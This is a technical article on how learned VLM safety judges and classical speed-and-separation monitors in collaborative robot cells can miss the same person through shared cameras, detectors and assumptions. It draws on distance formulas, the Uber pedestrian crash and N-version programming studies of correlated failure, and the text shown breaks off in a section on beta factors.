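# Shared perception failures in learned and classical robot safety layers

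## The two safety layers and what each needs to see

Collaborative robots are arms that work beside people without a fence, so sensors and software have to keep people safe. Engineers often install more than one protection. The classical one, speed and separation monitoring (SSM), slows or stops the robot when a person comes closer than a computed distance. A newer one uses a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, to judge from camera images whether the robot's situation or planned action is safe. Each protection works only if its sensors and software detect the people around the robot. If the two share cameras or detection software, failing to detect one person can make both fail.

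In one example setup, a robot arm works across a bench from a worker assembling gearboxes. The arm fetches housings, screws and tools, including a knife for trimming seals. An RGB-D camera above the bench captures a color image and a distance for each pixel, and both safety layers use its data.

### The judge

When the worker asks for the knife, the arm can present the handle or the blade, and its path, speed and distance from the worker may be the same either way. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a knife handoff as its example of a danger that a filter on physical motion cannot detect. A distance rule also has to allow very small gaps in any cell that permits handovers, because the worker's hand must reach the gripper. Limits on contact force are not enough either, because a blade cuts at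 forces that a blunt gripper could apply harmlessly. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a knife moving toward a hand in a separate class, "semantic dangers", which no contact threshold captures.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for such cases and publishes its prompt. Each query contains the robot's instruction, one color image and a short label for the planned interaction, such as "insert" or "pour". The judge model must decide whether the next step could cause harm and reply with a risk score between 0 and 1, the word ALLOW or REFUSE, and a brief reason. ALLOW lets the robot's command through unchanged. REFUSE replaces it with a command to hold still and, optionally, to open the gripper. The gripper option should be switched off when, for example, the robot is holding a knife over someone's hand.

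Each pair in the benchmark shows the same motion in the same scene, with one harmless version and one hazardous version, such as a robot handing a baby a toy or a knife. Robots do not reliably distinguish the two without help. On a real arm, a control model trained only on safe demonstrations completed the harmless handovers to a mannequin baby in 89% of trials and the hazardous one in 82%.

Other judges return different kinds of output. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) gave three VLMs the last 2 to 32 camera frames from a mobile robot, with or without its motion and laser data, and had them label the situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The VLMs were tested on recordings, so their labels never changed a robot's motion. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), one prompt instructs the model to return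 either the word "Safe" or the time at which the danger begins. The judge in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) can either reject a task outright or name pairs of objects that must not come together. Other software then locates those objects in the depth image and adjusts the robot's path to avoid the danger.

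To recognize the blade-first handover from the image, a judge would need to register the knife, its orientation and the worker's hand. Current models seem best at registering the knife. Shan and colleagues showed ten general-purpose models a scene and a planned motion. None exceeded 73% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe motions accepted, where guessing scores 50%. On the knife questions, the models reacted to the knife rather than to the hand's position. The wording of the instruction also has a large effect. Chen and colleagues' default judge caught 83% of hazardous scenes when given both instruction and image. With the instruction alone it caught 92%, but its rate of false refusals nearly doubled, and with the image alone it caught only 24%. A judge on the bench might therefore refuse "hand over the knife" because of the word "knife", which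 may be the right answer but isn't evidence that the judge would notice a worker.

A VLM judge is also slow. The default model took about 3 seconds per query, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 5 m. Chen and colleagues query it once when the task starts and then about every 20 control steps, relying on the latest verdict in between. Learned checks can be faster. The small classifier that Shan and colleagues trained on recorded robot accidents scores a planned motion in 32 milliseconds and reached 94% on the same questions. But it lacks the broad knowledge that makes a VLM attractive for judging situations nobody listed in advance.

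### The distance monitor

Many times a second, SSM measures the gap between the robot and the nearest person and computes the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. If the measured gap is smaller than this distance, SSM slows or stops the robot.

The calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for collaborative robots. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain, the 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, absorbed the specification into its normative text. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula in its usual form:

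$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

In the bench example, the worker approaches at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves toward the worker at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate, taking another 0.3 s to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's travel while the system reacts and the robot brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
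| $S_r$ | The robot's travel during the reaction time | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's travel while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | Intrusion margin: how far a body part can reach into the sensed area before the sensor registers it | assumed | 0.85 m |
| $Z_d + Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the person's position and in the robot's | assumed | 0.10 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | sum | **1.84 m** |

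The factor of one half appears because a robot that slows evenly covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses the same simplification. The 1.6 m/s is the value the specification prescribes when the person's speed isn't measured; it rises to 2.0 m/s when the gap is below 0.5 m.

The robot's own travel accounts for only 0.25 m of the 1.84 m. The intrusion margin $C$ makes up almost half, and its size depends on the sensor. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, ran separation monitoring with a single RGB-D camera and four kinds of neural network for finding people. They left out $C$ because each pixel of their camera covered less than a centimeter at 4 m, too little for the standard to count, and they included the depth error in $Z_d$ instead. Without $C$, the arm at the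 bench would need to react only when the worker came within 0.99 m, instead of 1.84 m. The distance would be somewhat larger once $Z_d$ allowed for the depth error, which their best method kept below 15 cm.

Cameras are appealing in practice because they can let the robot finish its work sooner. In ten runs of a screwing task, Bricher and Müller's best method finished more than 15% faster than the same robot with a laser scanner. But with cameras, more of the protection depends on the software that finds people. Their system was an uncertified feasibility study. It slowed the robot to a speed at which contact should do no harm instead of stopping it, so they also left out the robot's stopping distance, $S_s$.

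The other terms change while the robot is in service. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the closing speed stays at its bench value of 2.6 m/s. A reaction 60 ms slower adds 0.156 m to the required distance, braking that has weakened to 1.2 m/s² adds 0.70 m, and greater sensing uncertainty adds 0.10 m. Together they raise it from about 1.90 m to 2.86 m. A monitor still set to the old value would let the robot keep moving with a person 2.0 m away, which is 0.86 m too close.

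Installations differ in how the robot responds as the gap shrinks. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement, with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at its nominal speed while the worker is outside the warning field. Its permitted speed falls linearly as the worker moves from the warning boundary to the protective boundary, and it makes a monitored stop when the worker enters the protective field. If the bench had its protective boundary at 1.84 m and its warning boundary at 2.84 m, the arm would be limited to half its nominal speed when a worker was at 2.34 m.

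Slowing down also reduces the separation the robot needs. At 0.5 m/s and the same braking rate, the arm stops in 0.15 s and the required separation drops from 1.84 m to about 1.44 m. Many cells can therefore slow the robot when a worker passes and stop it only if the worker keeps approaching.

### A missed person has no gap

The formula gives only the gap that is required. To act on it, the monitor has to compare $S_p$ with the gap it measures, and it can measure only to people who appear in its data. If $D$ is the set of people the detector reports, and $d_i$ the distance to person $i$, the stopping rule reads:

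$$\text{stop if } \min_{i \in D} d_i < S_p$$

Suppose the worker crouches at the end of the bench, 0.6 m from the arm, and the detector reports nobody. $D$ is empty, so there is no $d_i$ to compare with 1.84 m, and the arm continues at full speed unless the designers have programmed it to slow down when nobody is detected. If a second worker stands in plain view 3 m away, the smallest measured gap is 3 m, and the rule still permits full speed. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the 0.6 m gap closes in 0.23 s. The system needs 0.4 s to react and stop, so even detecting the crouching worker at 0.6 m would be too late.

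Larger margins do not fix this. Raising $Z_d$ from 10 cm to 1 meter protects a worker whose position the camera gets wrong by a meter, but does nothing for a worker who is absent from the data. Bricher and Müller measured these two kinds of error separately. They compared the networks' output with a motion-capture system, used the position errors to set $Z_d$, and counted failed detections as robustness. They also report that in certain poses the recognition method they tested found no human body. The distance formula has no term for these failures. Bricher and Müller treat them as evidence about the reliability of the safety function, which is covered by ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, the general standards for safety-related controls.

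The gap in the rule affects only monitors that must first recognize a person. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam through a plane and signals a stop for anything it detects inside a set zone, so it has no recognition step that could fail, though it does have blind regions.

### Defense in depth and common causes

The usual response to an imperfect protection is defense in depth, which adds further layers so that harm occurs only if all of them fail on the same occasion. Kim and colleagues argue for this kind of design because physical and semantic checks fail in different ways. A physical filter cannot recognize that a knife handoff is dangerous, while a model that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose one gate that screens plans and a second that checks each motion command, but they do not measure how often one gate catches what the other misses. In *From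 bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that run on AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a harmless-sounding instruction can still produce a harmful motion, so checks on meaning need physical safeguards beneath them, with the hardware that touches the world as the last line of defense.

Much of this describes a division of labor, which is weaker than defense in depth. Only the judge is effective against the blade-first handover, and only the monitor is effective when a worker walks briskly toward the moving arm, because the judge's verdict would arrive seconds late. The two layers back each other up only where their tasks overlap, mainly when a person is in or near the robot's path. Designers do intend some overlap there. One *HomeSafe-Bench* prompt lists hitting people first among its examples of accidents, and another includes a distance under 50 cm from any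 person or object among its warning signs. On the bench, a judge that noticed the crouching worker before the arm set off could refuse the motion, and its slowness would matter much less. A second layer would be most useful in this case, when the judge most needs to detect a person the monitor has missed.

Whether it does depends on why the monitor failed. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more layers fail. It is also a common-mode failure if the layers fail in the same way, here by missing the same person. Suppose a pallet knocks the camera askew. The monitor now places the worker half a meter too far away, and the judge allows a handover because the gripper is cut off at the edge of its image and the knife is not visible. One cause has disabled both layers, but their errors differ, and a check on either output might expose the fault. The failure is common-mode if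 the worker instead crouches behind a gearbox housing, because both layers then receive a sharp, well-lit picture of a bench with nobody at it. The monitor has no gap to measure, the judge has no person to consider, and the two layers agree exactly as they would if both were working and the cell were empty.

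## Where the layers share cameras, person detectors and assumptions

On the bench, both safety layers depend on the overhead RGB-D camera's view of the worker. Software cleans and resizes the camera's images, then a person detector, usually a neural network, locates people in them for the monitor. The judge can use the raw image, the cleaned image or the detector's list of people, so the designer decides how much of this path the two layers share.

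### From light to stop command

The table lists the points where the layers can meet, roughly in the order in which the signal reaches them.

| Shared point | Example fault | Effect on the monitor | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of sight | A gearbox housing stands between worker and camera | Has no person to measure | Sees a housing |
| Camera mount and power | The camera hangs and repeats its last frame | Measures an old scene | Judges an old scene |
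| Camera clock | Frames carry a time stamp 0.2 s too late | Places a walking worker up to 0.32 m too far away | Little, next to its own delay of seconds |
| Calibration | A knock shifts the camera | Computes a wrong gap | Little, if it reads only the image |
| Image processing | Software discards valid depth values as noise | Loses part of the worker | None, if it reads the raw color image |
| Person detector | The worker scores just below the threshold | Has no person to measure | Reads "no people", if it relies on the same list |
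| Training data or pretrained network | The training images contain few crouching people | Weak on crouching people | Weak on the same people |
| Rule for an empty result | Either layer finds nobody | Allows full speed | Answers ALLOW |

A complete loss of data is the easiest fault to handle. If the camera loses power, no frames arrive, and the monitor can stop the robot as soon as one is overdue. A camera that repeats its last good frame is more dangerous, because if that frame shows an empty bench, both layers keep working normally as though the bench were still empty.

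The software uses calibration to locate the camera relative to the robot. A calibration error usually shifts a person's position in the data without removing them. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, University of York guidance on camera-based separation sensing, Wang, Wang and colleagues repeat the calibration five times and use the spread of the results, 5 cm in their cell, to enlarge the area around each person. That covers small errors, but many systems also crop the scene to a fixed workspace. A larger error can then make the system miss someone, because the crop deletes anyone whose computed position falls outside the boundary.

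Filtering depth images can also remove people from them. Bricher and Müller discard very small depth values because mismatches between the camera's two views produce false readings near zero. This is sensible when the camera is mounted well away from people, but a worker who leans close to the lens could disappear from the depth data. Having the judge read the color image is an easy way to keep the layers from sharing this fault.

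### What camera-based monitors rely on

Cameras are common in research on separation monitoring. The review *Perception and Computation for Speed and Separation Monitoring Architectures* lists 34 publications by sensor type. Of these, 21 use color, stereo or time-of-flight depth cameras, and only 7 of the 21 add a lidar (a laser distance sensor) or a thermal sensor.

*Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system of this kind. It used OpenPose, a neural network that marks keypoints such as the nose, wrists and hips in a color image, and then used the depth image to find how far away each keypoint was. The robot slowed or stopped depending on how far individual body parts were from individual parts of its arm. The later systems of Bricher and Müller and of Wang and colleagues have similar dependencies.

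| | Svarny and colleagues | Bricher and Müller | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | One Intel RealSense D435 | One Intel RealSense D435i | One overhead Kinect V2 |
| Person detector | OpenPose | Four networks, compared with one another | Mask R-CNN |
| Training images of people | COCO | COCO for three networks, PASCAL-Part for the fourth | COCO, up to 2,000 images |
| Status | Not safety-rated | Uncertified feasibility study | Uncertified, and not for use as the only safety system |

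Detectors in all three projects learned to recognize people from COCO, a public collection of labeled everyday photographs. Mask R-CNN, which outlines each person pixel by pixel, is also one of Bricher and Müller's four networks. A factory that bought monitors from two suppliers could therefore get the same network trained on the same pictures, and could not tell this from the outside of either product.

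Svarny and colleagues dropped every keypoint with a confidence below 0.6. They found that value by running OpenPose on a scene with no human in it, where every detection was false. This procedure measures false alarms, but not how many real people score below 0.6. Wang and colleagues discard detections below a threshold such as 80%, and point out that a person the network misses in one image may reappear in the next. This helps when a detection drops out briefly, but much less when a worker holds an awkward posture for ten seconds.

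All three systems also treat the absence of a detection as safe. Wang and colleagues draw one box around the operator and another around the robot, and call the situation safe when the boxes do not overlap. If the network finds no operator, there is only one box, so no overlap can trigger an alarm. Svarny and colleagues set the intrusion margin $C$ to zero because, they reasoned, nobody could enter their workspace undetected. This was reasonable in their laboratory, where they had arranged the camera to minimize occlusion, but it builds an assumption of perfect detection into the distance formula.

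In Bricher and Müller's system, the computed speed limit passes through a safety controller, an industrial computer built to handle its own faults safely, and reaches the robot over a safety-rated connection. The controller and connection protect the command in transit, but if the detection network misses the worker, they still transmit permission for full speed.

A monitor could instead store the depth image of the empty bench and allow full speed only while the camera measured the expected surfaces, treating anything unexplained as a person. The crouching worker's back would then stop the arm without any network recognizing it. A misplaced gearbox housing would also stop the arm, and the robot would lose much of the working time that made cameras attractive. Svarny and colleagues applied this idea in a limited way. Their robot slowed at once when a person came close, but returned to full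 speed only after a filter had confirmed that the person had left.

### When the judge and the geometry start from one image

Some designs connect the two layers deliberately. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a safety layer that checks the commands a learned control model sends to a robot arm. A vision-language model reads the task instruction and one color image, then names the single most critical obstacle, for example "Red milk carton". An object detector, GroundingDINO, searches the same image for that object and keeps only its most confident match. AEGIS then uses depth data to convert the match into a cloud of points, removes the farthest 20% of the points, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it.

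From there the protection is pure geometry. If $h$ is the distance between the obstacle's ellipsoid and another around the robot's gripper, the filter changes each command as little as possible while keeping

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h), \qquad \alpha(h) = 10h$$

The maximum speed at which the gap may shrink is proportional to its size. The limit is 1 m/s at 10 cm, 0.1 m/s at 1 cm, and zero when there is no gap. Hu and colleagues prove that under this limit the gripper never hits the obstacle if the perception is accurate and the ellipsoid encloses the object.

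In simulation, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17% to 69% when the arm could both move and rotate its gripper. Hu and colleagues trace the remaining collisions mainly to the perception steps, which sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or trimmed away part of its shape. Some also came from parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. The obstacles were household objects, so these figures don't show how often AEGIS would miss a worker. But the filter would depend on the VLM in the same way around people. If the VLM picks the milk carton as the obstacle, the filter guards the carton, and neither step protects a hand beside it. If the VLM finds no risk, the command passes unchanged.

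In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), both layers depend on the same 3D map of the objects in a scene. The system builds this map from roughly 50 to 200 RGB-D images and labels each object. A language model is used to set rules based on the labels, for instance that a cup of water must not pass above the laptop. The ordinary collision limits also come from the map, so neither layer protects an object that is missing from it. The method also assumes that nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so neither check accounts for a worker who steps up to the bench after the mapping.

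With the filter on, Brunke and colleagues recorded no violations in 40 trajectories. But they counted only violations of limits that the system had generated from its own map, so a collision with something missing from the map would not have counted. In a separate test, the language model produced 99% of the required semantic rules, though 40% of the rules it produced were unnecessary. It was given the names of the objects, so this test did not cover the earlier step of detecting them, where the system is most likely to miss a person.

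### How much independence modular guardrails require

Kim and colleagues anticipate shared errors. They want a guardrail to share no parameters, training objectives or optimization procedures with the model it checks. It should also minimize "statistical coupling", meaning overlaps such as common training data that could make both go wrong on the same input. They suggest adding sensors to cross-check what the robot perceives.

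Kim and colleagues also concede that a guardrail's independence may be hard to ensure when it is itself a large pretrained model, because models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey by Li, Yin and colleagues, reports that most models that control robots from images take their image-processing component from a pretrained network such as CLIP or SigLIP, and that developers usually leave it frozen or adjust it only lightly. A guardrail built on the same network would start from nearly the same description of the scene as the controller it is supposed to check. Kim and colleagues call for metrics of shared failure risk but do not propose one.

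The separation they ask for is mainly between the guardrail and the model it guards. Inside the guardrail, they want modules with non-overlapping responsibilities. This helps with maintenance and testing, but it means no module has the job of looking for a person another has missed. In one of their examples, one module also depends on another's output. A household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A simple semantic rule would freeze the robot with the pan in its grip. In their design, the monitoring layer turns the child into a moving keep-out region, and the gate that checks motion commands uses that region to keep the arm 1.0 m away instead of the usual 0.3 m.

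This is a better response than freezing, and it works because both gates use the same representation of the child. That also means both fail if the monitoring layer does not detect the child, since the gate that screens plans has no basis for rejecting a plan and the gate that checks motions has no region to avoid. Here, coordinating the safety layers makes them less independent. Kim and colleagues argue for both coordination and independence but do not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

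### One missed worker in four designs

The worker is again crouching 0.6 m from the arm, this time in the open, to pick up a dropped screw. The overhead camera can clearly see the worker's bent back but not the face or hands. The detector gives this shape a confidence of 0.55, and the software discards any detection below 0.6.

If both layers use the same camera and detector, they both miss the worker when the detector does. The judge receives a list with no people on it, so it checks the instruction, the tool and the planned path as if nobody were at the bench, and adds no protection for this worker. A designer might still choose this arrangement because VLMs are poor at locating things in space, and a list of measured positions makes up for that.

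When two models share one camera, the judge receives the image itself and might recognize the worker's back. Bricher and Müller found that two networks using the same type of camera can perform differently. While a test subject lifted boxes 3.5 m away, the network that draws a box around each person failed in 7% of samples, and Mask R-CNN failed in none. Both were trained on COCO. The test had a single subject and neither network was a VLM, so it shows only that a second model can help. How often a judge would help still has to be measured. If the worker moves half a meter and the housing blocks the camera's view, the image has no pixels of a person for either model to detect.

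A second camera of the same kind, at the other end of the bench, helps when the housing blocks the first camera's view, or when one camera has a dirty lens or a knocked mount. It helps less with the posture if both cameras feed the same detector with the same threshold, and it doesn't help if the whole room is dark. The benefit also depends on how the software uses the two views. If a detection from either camera stops the arm, only one of them needs to see the worker. Requiring both cameras to agree reduces false alarms, but a miss by either one then cancels the other's detection. AEGIS has a second depth camera behind the scene, but its VLM and object detector use only the front image. The rear camera improves the shape of obstacles that the front camera has already found, but an obstacle visible only from behind is never identified.

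Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of failure. A safety laser scanner works in the dark because it times the return of its own light, and it has no recognition step that could fail when a person bends over. It still needs a line of sight, and a housing can block a laser as well as a camera. A sensor in the robot's joints doesn't need a line of sight. Svarny and colleagues kept a joint-based layer running beneath their camera system, in which the robot estimated outside forces on its joints and reacted to a collision.

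The force-sensing layer shares no hardware with the camera, but it has a hidden dependence on it, because the camera has to work for a collision to be mild. The researchers calculated that contact with a person's chest is acceptable at up to 0.50 m/s, so they set the arm's reduced speed at 0.42 m/s. Its full speed was 1 m/s, and it slowed down only if the camera system detected the worker. If the system missed the worker, the arm could hit them at up to twice the acceptable speed, although the force sensing would probably still register the collision.

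### Different sensors behind one classifier

A crash on a public road shows how a system can lose the benefit of different sensors after they have collected their data. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). KPBS (2019) reported that the vehicle combined radar, lidar and a camera, which gave it three physically different ways to detect someone in the road.

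The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB text quoted in *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News). Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on the System Safety mailing list, explains that each new label made the software compute her path from scratch. The software therefore had no reliable trajectory, and no rule could make it brake for an object on a collision course regardless of what the object was. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, adds that 1.5 seconds before impact the system still planned to steer around her as a stationary obstacle.

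Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That is the company's estimate, but it fits the view that the fault lay in the processing and not in the sensors. The car also came with Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which did not depend on Uber's classifier. But the two layers shared a radio band, and according to the mailing-list post, Uber had switched Volvo's system off because its radar frequencies were too close to those of Uber's own radar.

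Classification was one of several failures. The NTSB named the inattention of the human backup operator as the probable cause and also faulted Uber's safety management. Herzberg's case also differs from a miss on the bench because the system reported an object but got its identity and path wrong. The same weakness would still appear in a robot cell that fed a laser scanner and a camera into one person detector and stopped only when it detected a person. Even if the scanner measured the crouching worker's legs correctly, the arm would keep moving because the combined shape scored 0.55.

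Such a design is easier to justify in a car, which cannot brake hard for every plastic bag. A robot arm at a bench can stop for an unidentified object, losing only a few seconds of work. The scanner remains useful as a second layer if its stop signal goes straight to the robot's safety controller, where no classifier can override it.

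## How likely both layers are to miss the same person

The value of a second safety layer depends mainly on how often it catches people the first layer misses. Its overall miss rate can be a poor guide to that. For example, suppose the monitor and the judge each miss 1 in 100 encounters, where an encounter is any occasion when someone comes within reach of the bench's arm.

If the monitor's and the judge's misses are independent, the judge is as likely to miss a person the monitor has missed as one it has detected. With a miss rate of 0.01 for each layer, the chance that both miss is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 encounter in 10,000. At 200 encounters per shift, the bench would average one double miss every 50 shifts. Neither layer protects the worker during a double miss, though the arm may be moving elsewhere and cause no injury.

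### Equal miss rates, 32 times the double misses

Some people are much harder to detect than others. Suppose that 2% of encounters are hard, because the worker is crouching, half hidden or in poor light, and that each layer misses 40% of these. For the overall rate to stay at 1%, the miss rate $e$ on the other 98% must satisfy

$$0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98\,e = 0.01$$

which gives $e \approx 0.00204$, or about 0.2%. Suppose also that the layers err independently within each group, so that the judge misses 40% of hard encounters whether or not the monitor has missed them. Both layers then miss the same person in

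$$0.02 \times 0.40^2 + 0.98 \times 0.00204^2 \approx 0.0032$$

of encounters, or 0.32%. This is 32 times the independent figure, although neither layer has become any worse. The table gives the counts for a million encounters.

| | Encounters | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20,000 | 8,000 | 3,200 |
| Easy | 980,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | **3,204** |
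| Total if misses were independent | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | **100** |

The layers do not influence each other, but 80% of the monitor's misses come from the hard 2% of encounters, which are also hard for the judge. The judge therefore misses about 32% of the people the monitor misses, rather than the 1% it would miss if the two layers' misses were independent. Adding the judge cuts the number of undetected people to about a third, and both layers still miss the same person at the bench roughly once every one and a half shifts.

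The 2% and the 40% are invented figures. The double-miss rate depends on how concentrated the misses are. If each layer's 8,000 hard misses came from 40,000 encounters, at a miss rate of 20%, the double-miss rate would be 0.16%. If they came from 10,000 encounters, at a miss rate of 80%, it would be 0.64%. A supplier could truthfully advertise "99% of people detected" in all of these cases.

Even within the hard group, it is optimistic to assume that layers sharing a camera miss people independently. A 40% miss rate could mean that each layer has a separate 40% chance of missing the worker in every hard encounter. It could also mean that a gearbox housing hides the worker completely in 40% of hard encounters, while both layers detect the worker easily in the other 60%. Testing each layer alone would give the same miss rate in both cases, but in the second case the layers always miss together,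 which raises the double-miss rate to about 0.8%.

### Why varying difficulty breaks independence

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, a method proposed in 1978. Several teams write a program to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to write.

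Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs written independently need not fail independently. For each input $x$, they define $\theta(x)$ as the share of all the programs people might write to the specification that fail on $x$. Two programs drawn at random both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

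$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be the squared average. The variance of the difficulty adds to that. For the bench, detectors replace programs and encounters replace inputs. $\theta$ is 0.40 for hard encounters and 0.00204 for easy ones, so its average is 0.01 and its variance is about 0.0031. Adding the squared average, 0.0001, to the variance again gives 0.0032.

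The added term is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. Making the programs more reliable does not by itself make them independent. Eckhardt and Lee use the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with the condition picked at random. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The difference is small because the difficulty hardly varies in this example, whereas the difficulty of detecting people can vary from almost zero to almost one.

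Eckhardt and Lee studied majority votes. In one of their examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Having five programs vote cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, while the independence formula gives an improvement of more than 100,000-fold. For some distributions of difficulty, adding programs even made the result worse, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on an input that most programs get wrong. This is a reason to let any one layer stop the arm. If three detectors each miss 60% of some group of encounters, independently within that group, a majority vote misses 65% of them, but a rule that stops on any detection misses only 22%.

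The formula describes an average over randomly drawn pairs, so two particular detectors may do better or worse. Designers can also choose them to be different. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions developed by deliberately different methods, and shows that this lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Each layer then has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance:

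$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_M]\,E[\theta_J] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_M, \theta_J)$$

where $M$ stands for the monitor and $J$ for the judge. If the 2% of encounters that are hard for the monitor never overlap with the 2% that are hard for the judge, the covariance is negative. The double-miss rate drops to about 0.004%, better than independence. Real layers will fall somewhere between this and the shared-camera case.

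Engineers rarely know the difficulty function of a piece of software, so *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats the model as essentially conceptual. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* partly solves this problem for systems in which one channel is hardware only. Engineers may know how the hardware's difficulty varies, and that is enough to set a cautious upper limit on the probability that both channels fail together.

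Suppose a simple beam sensor misses 10% of people in the 5% of encounters that take place partly behind a fixture, and practically nobody elsewhere. A camera system misses 1% of people, and nobody knows which. If all of the camera's misses happen behind the fixture, both sensors miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of encounters. This is 20 times the 0.005% expected if the two sensors' misses were independent overall. The rate can't exceed 0.1% wherever the camera's misses fall, as long as the sensors err independently at a given position.

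### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to one specification, without discussing the work among themselves. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program was given a different set so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and checked the outputs against those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests.

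The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together in about 126 cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. Their test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

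The excess varied enormously from pair to pair. The programs in each pair below came from different universities.

| Pair | Failures of each in a million cases | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.1 | 325 |
| 8 and 22 | 323 and 9,656 | 3.1 | 36 |
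| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. Program 22 was the least reliable program, with ten times as many failures as program 20, but it would have covered 287 of program 8's 323 failures. The same could happen with safety layers, where choosing the second detector for its accuracy may provide a worse backup than choosing a less accurate one.

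About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The participant with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes.

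The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not apply to other software, and they do not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the study. Knight and Leveson objected that these critics had described it inaccurately, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

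Neural networks fail differently from hand-written programs, so the tenfold excess is not an estimate for a robot cell. But the students shared little beyond a specification and perhaps some textbooks, and there is no obvious reason to expect person detectors trained on the same images to fail more independently than the students' programs did.

### The beta factor and the 65-point checklist

Engineers who design machine controls usually allow for shared failures with a single number, the beta factor $\beta$. In a system with two channels, either of which can stop the machine, $\beta$ is the fraction of one channel's dangerous failures whose cause also disables the other. If each channel fails dangerously once in 100 years and $\beta$ is 2%, a common cause disables both about once in 5,000 years. The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 fixes $\beta$ at 2%. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026),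 a technical report that supplements the standard, gives formulas for other values.

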